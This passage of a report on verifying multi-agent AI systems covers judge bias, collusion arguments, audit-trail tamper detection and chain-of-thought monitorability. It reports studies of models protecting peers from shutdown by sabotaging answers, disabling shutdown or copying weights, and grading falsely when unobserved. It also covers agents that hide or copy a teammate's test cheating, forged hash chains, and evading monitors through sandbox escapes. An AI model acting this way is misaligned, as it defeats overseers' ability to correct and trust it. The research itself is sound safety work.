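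Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when they tested nine judges on free-text answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from its own family as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time, although the smaller model did worse on a multiple-choice version with known answers, scoring 41% to Llama's 51%. Excluding a model from judging its own work therefore removes only part of the bias.

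More recent models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that practising physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model with good answers would not look biased for ranking them highly. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

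Hiding names, as human institutions often do to prevent favouritism, made almost no difference here. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias shrank slightly, by about 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also left it almost unchanged. The models probably respond to familiar style or reasoning, which a blind review does not hide. The results show that judges rank their own work higher than others do, but not whose ranking is closer to good medicine, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers.

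However, *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, found no strong tendency for judges to pass more answers from their own family. Its judges decided whether a response was acceptable, which may leave less room for taste than ranking eight competent answers. This explanation is uncertain, because Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-preference persisted even with yes-or-no criteria.

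### What another developer's model adds

Using a different developer's model as the checker helps, but less than one might expect. *When Does a Second Model Help?* extends the planted-error experiment described earlier to reviewers from other developers. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also produced the material, together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

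Those two reviewers still missed 65 of the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have shared about 54, and the difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.3. Part of the gain may also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. On the material where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude.

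The best reviewer also depends on the material. Claude scored highest on code, but every reviewer from another developer beat it on technical tutorials. The outside reviewers also made mistakes of their own, sometimes reporting that a real tool or feature did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from their training data.

A developer's name is a poor guide to how independent a model is. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and keeping only the best model from each developer lowered that to 1.93. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got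 wrong, though no public information connects the two. Researchers also define model families differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts a model before and after its final training as two families, a distinction too fine for a firm to rely on when looking for independent checkers.

Measuring the overlap directly is safer. The firm in the payment example could plant known frauds among its invoices, count how many get past both approvers, and choose the pair with the fewest joint misses. It could also add a program that compares the supplier's bank details with a verified list. The program will miss many frauds, but its misses have little to do with persuasive wording that might sway a language model. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators as well as different model families, which also reduces the risk that one owner controls both sides of a check.

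### Would advanced agents collude?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks that setting AIs to watch one another will stop working once they are capable enough. If twenty systems far more intelligent than their builders would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they would have a reason to cooperate. They may not need to negotiate, because each could predict how the others reason and cooperate if it expects enough of them to do the same. People could not predict the systems well enough to join such an arrangement, so the balance of power would exist only among the AIs.

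Giving AI systems different goals would not be enough to prevent collusion. Two systems that want to use the world's resources in incompatible ways may both choose a 50% chance of getting everything over being shut down by people. Only exactly opposed goals, where each gain for one is an equal loss for the other, would remove every reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky argues that current training methods give developers far too little control to create such goals. He also thinks building systems that spy on each other is dangerous, because they must learn to reason about deception.

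Drexler had already answered a version of this objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and restated the answer in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Drexler argues that intelligence alone does not make collusion likely, and that collusion depends on conditions designers can control.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that must take part | Few | Many |
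| If one agent refuses | The scheme still works | The scheme fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different, sometimes opposed |
| Communication | Any agent can reach any other | Few channels, fixed in advance |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One at a time, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Withheld from many |

Drexler argues that ordinary engineering already favours the right-hand column. A designer who wants good answers will have several different systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. Humans choose among the plans, and specialised agents carry out small steps. Each system can be a fixed model that starts every problem with no memory of past dealings on which to build trust. A deceptive plan then has to get past every critic, and a critic gains by exposing it.

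This reply is convincing for the systems Drexler has in mind, which mostly answer questions, but it applies to fewer of the agents that companies now run. Companies may want agents that remember past work, read one another's files and run for days, and each of these features brings a system closer to the conditions in the left-hand column. The July 2026 agents were numerous, but they still met most of those conditions, as they were mostly copies of one model and had a channel nobody had authorised. Drexler's argument is also weak when a single approver checks a single drafter, because only two agents have to cooperate.

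Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Yudkowsky accepts that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but doubts that such systems could do enough to protect people before stronger ones arrive. Drexler thinks they could, by helping with engineering, planning and testing defences. Neither has proved his case, but Drexler's conditions are useful to designers today because most of them can be checked in an actual system.

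### Agents that protect or report one another

Experiments with current models suggest that a checker may side with the agent it checks even when the two have made no agreement. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model a task and let it learn about its past dealings with another AI model that faced shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other model by introducing errors into their answers, disabling the shutdown process or trying to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server. The behaviour was stronger when the other model had cooperated, with rates of up to 99%, but it also occurred when that model had been uncooperative.

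In some tests, a model graded its peer. Fortune (2026) reported that some models appeared to grade accurately when they expected people to be watching and altered the scores when they did not. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told the magazine that "the peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all". The models had picked up the relationship from documents in their working environment.

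Why they did this is unclear. In a second article, Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers see several possible explanations. The models may be imitating the way people protect one another in their training text, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A later replication with five of the models found no significant difference between protecting an AI from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired, which supports explanations that are not specific to AI.

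This matters for the argument between Yudkowsky and Drexler, because the protecting model had neither negotiated with its peer nor been promised anything. Protecting the peer also did not serve the model's assigned goal, whereas trading agents that keep prices high do serve theirs. Limiting communication would not have prevented the behaviour, since the models read about their peers in files. Withholding knowledge, the last condition in Drexler's table, looks more promising. A grader that is not told whose work it is grading, or that a low score leads to shutdown, has less reason to protect anyone. The high rates come from scenarios built to reveal this behaviour, so they do not show how often a checker in ordinary use would protect a peer.

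*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents report a colleague that cheats. The researchers formed 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model, and gave every agent a programming task in which one of five automatic tests contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass all five. A fourth teammate, which the researchers controlled, then posted that it had cheated, posted that it had left the test failing, with an explanation, or stayed silent.

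About 30% of agents whose teammate admitted cheating mentioned it in their final report to the user. The rate depended mainly on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported the teammate in 87% to 97% of cases, while the five models from other developers did so in 0% to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, so part of that gap reflects inattention rather than loyalty. The reporting rate was 31% when agents were told that a human auditor was reading the team's chat and 29% when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance.

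Drexler's scheme relies on at least one agent refusing to go along, and these results show that adding agents may not produce a refusal. Three copies of a model that seldom reports misconduct will probably all stay quiet, just as three copies of a model with a blind spot will all miss the same fault. One agent from a family that usually reports could be a better safeguard than several from families that don't. However, none of the agents had been told to report misconduct, and a rule requiring it might raise reporting rates considerably.

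The teammate's message also changed what some agents did. When the teammate stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated, compared with 66.2% when it admitted cheating and 55.7% when it described the honest course. The effect was much larger on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. The message made no difference to the two Claude models, which never cheated, or to GPT-5.6 Sol, which always did. Some agents also adopted the teammate's excuse. One wrote in its reasoning that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning that the team writes the expected answer straight into the code.

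### Who appoints and pays the checker

A check can also fail because of how the checker is chosen. The best evidence comes from human auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have yearly pollution audits but chose and paid their own auditors. An honest auditor risked losing customers to a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, described a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

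Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
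- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A second team repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their emissions. Auditors who worked under both arrangements were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest people. Most of the changes were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

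An AI checker has no customers to lose, but the people who run it can recreate the same conflict of interest. Suppose the team responsible for the drafting agent also selects the approver. Rejected payments slow the team down, so it adjusts the approver's instructions after each complaint, or tries several models and keeps the one that rejects the fewest payments. Eventually the firm has a lenient approver, even though no agent colluded and nobody meant to weaken the check. Training can have the same effect if the developer rewards an approver for the number of payments it completes.

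The changes in Gujarat suggest how to avoid this. Someone outside the drafting team should appoint the approver and control its instructions, and the firm should judge the approver by how many planted frauds it catches and how many honest invoices it rejects. A person or a different kind of system can recheck a random sample of approvals. Assigning approvers at random makes it harder for a drafter to adapt to one approver's weaknesses, and it is easier to do with software than with people. But this helps little if all the approvers have the same weaknesses.

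## Audit trails: what is recorded and how tampering is exposed

Rechecking a sample of approvals, as the Gujarat experiment suggests, requires a record of what the approver saw and did, which an audit trail is meant to supply. Most software already keeps logs, but mainly to help engineers find bugs. These logs often omit who authorised an action, and whoever runs the software can usually edit them. A record that has to settle a dispute needs fuller entries and protection from the people and agents it describes. In the July 2026 incident, some agents altered parts of their own records.

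### What an entry contains

Suppose a finance manager allows a buying agent to spend up to $5,000 on renewing a software licence. The buying agent passes the job to a payment agent from a different vendor, and $18,000 leaves the firm's account. A useful audit trail entry for that payment has seven parts.

| Part of the entry | In this example |
|---|---|
| Agent and model version | The payment agent, with the exact version of its model and instructions |
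| Principal | The firm, through its finance manager |
| Permission relied on | The buying agent's request, and the manager's limit behind it |
| Inputs | The invoice and the buying agent's message |
| Action | Transfer $18,000 to the licence supplier |
| Result | The bank accepted the transfer |
| Time | 14:05 on 3 March |

Without the permission, the log shows only that the buying agent asked for a payment and the payment agent made it. Several explanations fit that record, and studying the payment more closely won't show which is right. The manager may have raised the limit to $18,000 and forgotten, in which case neither agent did anything wrong. The buying agent may have requested $18,000 despite its $5,000 limit, in which case the firm should complain to that agent's vendor. Or the buying agent may have passed on the correct limit and the payment agent exceeded it, which would make the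 payment agent's vendor answerable.

The entry therefore needs to point back to the one recording that the permission was granted. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a format that does this. When one agent delegates work to another, the entry names the requesting agent, identifies the request in that agent's log and states how much authority came with it. The paper calls this delegation provenance (provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of data or a permission). It also recommends that whoever gives a permission sign it cryptographically, because otherwise an agent could itself type "approved by the finance manager" into the record.

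The format also separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran. This matters for attacks like the one Jing found, in which an agent got approval for a description of an action and then swapped the file. A log with a single "action" field might show only the harmless description. Other fields record which rules were applied to the action, the resulting decision and which documents the agent had read.

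Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the safety rule that had evaluated a dangerous command and got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching the right field in the structured log returned only that entry. The researchers wrote both the incident and the searches, so the benefit may be smaller in a real investigation.

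The recorder leaves out the model's chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while reasoning. It does so because formats differ between developers, the text may contain private or proprietary material, and some developers' contracts may forbid logging it. Investigators lose evidence as a result, though how much depends on whether the text accurately reflects what drives the model's actions.

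### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, which serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a library. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, even a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

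A hash chain uses this function to tie each entry to all the earlier ones. If H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with entry i, then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0), that everyone knows. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so the latest fingerprint depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose the log of the licence payment has four entries:

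1. The finance manager permits the buying agent to spend up to $5,000.
2. The buying agent asks the payment agent to pay $18,000.
3. The payment agent pays $18,000.
4. The bank confirms the transfer.

Someone who wants to protect the buying agent's vendor changes the amount in entry 2 to $5,000 to make it look as if the payment agent overspent. The table shows what happens to the fingerprints, which are invented and shortened here.

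| Entry | Fingerprint stored at the time | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 4b90 | e215 |
| 3 | d3a8 | 08fc |
| 4 | 91f7 | 5a6d |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets e215 for entry 2, finds 4b90 in the log and knows that something has changed. If the forger replaces 4b90 with e215, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because its hash, d3a8, was computed from the old value. Correcting d3a8 moves the mismatch to entry 4.

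But the forger can correct entry 4 too. The log then ends in 5a6d, and every fingerprint matches, so the auditor finds nothing wrong. Recomputing four fingerprints takes a computer far less than a second, and a log of thousands of entries isn't much harder. So a hash chain stored entirely on the forger's machine gives little protection against a forger who understands it.

The forgery fails if someone else holds a copy of the original final fingerprint, 91f7. The firm could send the latest fingerprint to its outside accountant every hour. The accountant wouldn't need to see any payments, and 91f7 reveals almost nothing about them, but no altered version of the four entries will produce it. The accountant's copy also exposes the deletion of entries from the end of the log. It doesn't protect entries written after the last delivery, so the longer the firm waits between deliveries, the more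 a forger can rewrite.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Replaying it catches careless edits, but it can't rule out that someone recomputed the whole chain or removed the last few entries unless the auditor also has a signature the forger cannot produce or a fingerprint stored outside the log. The paper lists both as additions for stronger deployments.

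### Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million

A chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry. To show an auditor that entry 2 belongs to a log of a million entries, the firm would have to hand over nearly all the later ones so that the auditor could recompute the final fingerprint. This is slow and exposes a lot of business unrelated to the dispute.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. If the four entries above have fingerprints a, b, c and d, the software computes one fingerprint from a and b, another from c and d, and a third from those two results. An outsider keeps a copy of this last fingerprint, called the root.

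To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the firm gives the auditor the entry, the fingerprint a, and the combined fingerprint of c and d. The auditor computes b from the entry, combines it with a, combines the result with the combined fingerprint of c and d, and compares the final result with the root. If they match, the entry was in the log when the software computed the root. The check doesn't reveal what entries 1, 3 and 4 contain.

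That proof needed two extra fingerprints for a log of four entries. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so the proof needs three for eight entries and 20 for 1,048,576. Each fingerprint is 32 bytes, so 20 take up only 640 bytes.

The proof covers only one entry. If the manager granted a permission on Monday and withdrew it on Tuesday, the firm could show a valid proof of Monday's entry without mentioning Tuesday's. An auditor who needs to know whether a permission was still in force has to see all the later entries that could have changed it.

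### False entries and missing ones

Fingerprints can show that a record has stayed the same since they were taken, but not that an entry was true when it was written or that the record is complete. If the payment agent writes "$5,000" in the log while transferring $18,000, the chain will preserve the false entry.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a log can pass its hash-chain check even if its entries were false when written. They tested aider, a coding agent's harness, which is the software that runs a model's tool calls and usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to aider and made it falsify its own record as it worked. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

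Records can also be incomplete without anybody tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The resulting log looked complete. Rejections for this reason or one other affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Numbering the log entries wouldn't have exposed the omissions, because only recorded events would have been numbered.

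Reading a record carefully is a less reliable way to detect tampering than checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not detect them, so cruder alterations would be easier to spot.

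An agent that can reach the recorder can change the recorder itself as well as write false entries. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These cases are a good reason to run the recorder where agents cannot change it.

Even a well-placed recorder misses any action that bypasses it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise that their system's record is complete. Agents use their tools through a gateway, and they suggest running this gateway inside protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it.

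### Three designs from 2026

The three designs published in 2026 differ mainly in what they record and in who writes it down.

| | Ojewale and colleagues, January | Bindschaedler and colleagues, September | Dai and colleagues, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Training, testing, deployment and human approvals | Each action an agent takes, with its permission | Messages to and from the model, programs run and files changed |
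| Who writes it | The organisation's own tools and staff | A recorder run by the agent's operator | A process outside the harness |
| How it exposes tampering | Hash chain | Hash chain, Merkle trees and fingerprints on a public blockchain | Comparison with the harness's own record |
| Test material | A demonstration, with nothing measured | Mostly simulated events | Real runs of coding agents |
| Main result | The software can be added to existing tools | Detected every simulated attack | Detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records |

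#### Recording how a system came to be in use

Ojewale and colleagues focus mostly on decisions people make before an agent acts. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version was running, what instructions it had and who had approved it. That information is often scattered across emails, configuration files and engineering tools.

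Their design puts these events in one chronological log. Each approval has its own entry with a named owner, a reason and a scope, so an organisation can require an approval entry before any deployment. Waivers, which permit exceptions to the normal rules, also have their own entries. Every entry has standard fields for the time, actor, model and deployment, but none for the permission behind an individual action. In the licence example, the log might therefore show who approved the payment agent for use but not who authorised the $18,000.

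A small working prototype of an audit trail records training runs and requests to a deployed model, and gives staff a command for entering approvals. Its developers did not measure its speed, its storage needs or whether it helps investigators. They point out that a log can show the order of events without showing that one caused another.

#### Recording each action

The Agent Flight Recorder comes closer to what a multi-agent system needs, because it records individual actions and traces delegation from one agent to another. It chains the entries, groups them into batches of 100 and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then combines each batch's root with the previous batch's fingerprint to make a new fingerprint, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It publishes the new fingerprint on a blockchain, which holds the outside copy.

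Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With the hash chain alone, they detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten. They missed changes to the final entry because no later entry depended on it. Adding Merkle trees allowed them to detect those changes too.

In a harder test, they produced a second history that was internally consistent, much like the forged chain that ended in 5a6d. Checking the chain and the trees exposed none of the ten forgeries, while comparison with the published fingerprints exposed all ten. This result is more informative because a competent forger would recompute the fingerprints.

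The overhead is small. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing a fingerprint for publication. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it, at the assumed fees. At one event per second, a forger would have about 100 seconds to rewrite events before the next fingerprint was published. Shortening that to ten seconds would raise the price on the cheaper network to about $23.

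The researchers acknowledge that a blockchain is often unnecessary. For a firm's internal audits, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. Two companies that trust the same auditor or timestamping service can send their fingerprints to it. Publishing on a blockchain is most useful when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party, which could easily happen when agents from different owners meet on the open internet. The researchers compared these options in theory but did not test the alternatives to a blockchain.

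Detection of every simulated attack and detection of 64 of 66 alterations are measures of different things. The Flight Recorder's tests covered changes to entries already written. Once an attacker controls the machine, new entries may be false from the start, a limit Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described in their 1999 work on secure logs.

#### Adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues address that problem by having two parties record the same events. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log written by the agent's own software.

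A harness has to exchange messages with the model, and it has to act on its environment by running programs or changing files. In their solution, a separate process records both in a ledger that the harness cannot edit. If an entry appears only in the ledger, the harness omitted it from its own record. Entries found only in the harness's record were fabricated or altered. A program compares the two by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on a reader's judgement.

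The researchers fixed those rules before running GPT-5.5 in three harnesses. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations they introduced. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found that SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from 15 of them. An earlier test shows why fixing the rules in advance matters. In that test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The number of clean records flagged fell to one after the researchers added exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself.

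They also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert fabrications that would pass. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how often. A one-line change then let each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record. This caught every attempt in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

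A harness can also try to corrupt the ledger by deceiving the model. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness change any failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result. The false result then appeared in the ledger's copy of the messages, but the ledger had also recorded the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, and there were no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

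Whoever runs the ledger could still rewrite it. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This check works only when an outside provider runs the model and keeps copies. A company that runs its own model, as OpenAI did in July, would need someone outside the company to keep the copies.

This is the strongest evidence of the three, though it covers only coding agents on 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each. The design also doesn't replace the others. The ledger would show that the payment agent sent $18,000, but has no field for the manager's $5,000 limit. A firm that expects disputes over delegated work needs to record the permission in a structured entry, have a second writer confirm the action, and have an outsider hold the fingerprints.

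### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor how it operates. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the logs must also show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

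Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* explains that Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

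| High-risk system | Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

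Many multi-agent systems will fall outside these rules. An agent that pays a firm's invoices, for example, probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Where the rules do apply, Article 12 requires records but not hash chains, outside copies or a second writer, so a log that its owner could freely rewrite might still satisfy the article's wording. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures, like the licence payment, come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

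Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging*, in May 2026. It covers how to choose which events to log, how long to keep them, and how to protect the log and people's privacy. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common logging capabilities for AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that both were unfinished, with the international standard in final draft and the European one open for comment. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had aimed to make the standards for the Act available by the end of 2026.

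According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each published standard against the Act before deciding whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a standard can benefit from a presumption that they comply with the law only if the standard is listed.

### Privacy, secrecy and storage

A detailed log of agents' work also records information about the people they work for. It may contain customers' messages, medical details or a minute-by-minute account of what employees asked for. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs as an excuse to watch workers and users. They recommend recording as little personal text as possible and logging every time someone opens the records.

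Tamper protection makes personal data harder to delete, because removing one person's data from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain. The Flight Recorder avoids this by chaining only short records that contain each event's fingerprint and storing the full content elsewhere, encrypted. Destroying the right encryption keys makes the content unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law, since the remaining details, such as times and tool names, may still identify a person. Fingerprints can also leak information. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of every possible phone number and look for a match, so designers should mix a secret random value into short or predictable data before computing its fingerprint.

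Encryption also lets a firm share part of its log. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. But the keys for a batch all derive from one batch key, and a court that obtained it could read the whole batch. Companies that won't show each other their logs can exchange signed references to particular entries, which commit each side to a version of events that an auditor could later inspect. If the log's owner loses or withholds the content, a published fingerprint proves that a record existed but not what was in it.

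Storage is a smaller problem. At 512 bytes per event, a million events take up about half a gigabyte, although real entries that include whole files or web pages would be larger. A second writer roughly doubles the total, since the ledger that Dai and colleagues used has to hold at least 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. It actually held 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their entire log at every step and the ledger kept each version. Finding the few entries that matter is likely to be harder than storing the rest, because a busy system can produce millions of entries, more than any human team could read.

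## Reading the record: logged reasoning and the tracing of faults

An investigator reading the log after the $18,000 licence payment would want to know why the buying agent asked for more than its limit and which agent's mistake let the payment through. The firm also has to decide who reads the log when nobody has complained, because fraud can go unnoticed for years, even in an intact log, if no one looks for it.

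### Whether written reasoning shows why an agent acted

An investigator can look for a motive in the agent's chain of thought, but a model generates this text much as it generates any other output, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the action. The buying agent may have written that the renewal cost $18,000 and the deadline was that day, yet acted for other reasons. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* when it reflects the model's actual reasoning, which even a readable explanation may not do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed).

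Researchers can't fully observe a model's actual reasoning, so they test indirectly whether its written reasoning is faithful. One common method is to add a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, and the researcher asks again with a note that a professor favours C. If the model now answers C, the note probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions the note. If the note changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 30 of those cases, the model scores 75%. Questions where the answer stayed the same don't count, because the reasoning need not mention a hint that had no effect.

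This test covers only the influences that a researcher thought to plant. A hint is also simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down, so a model that fails to mention hints could still write out its plan for a complicated fraud.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, therefore adds two other kinds of test. One uses problems with known solution paths and checks whether the text shows which path the model took. The other checks whether a monitor reading the text can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a software test. The researchers score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it leaves alone, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

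These tests measure *monitorability*, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability requires less than complete faithfulness. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that the text only has to reveal the thinking the model used it for. If a harmful task is too hard for the model to do without writing, the plan has to appear in the text, so it doesn't matter if the model answers easy questions for reasons it never states. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much a model can do without writing, which changed a great deal in 2026.

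### The state of monitorability in late 2026

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that watching a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.
OpenAI followed it in March 2026 with *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that struggles to control what it writes while reasoning will have trouble keeping a plan out of the text.

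By December, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings by 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Both numbers are estimates of difficulty, but an independent test is broadly consistent with them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates probably 15 to 40 minutes on a wider range of tasks. The same team had used data up to April 2026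 to forecast that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do this unprompted.

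In another AISI test, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model whose developer AISI did not name. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused the task, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an undetected escape. The version of Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested had its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

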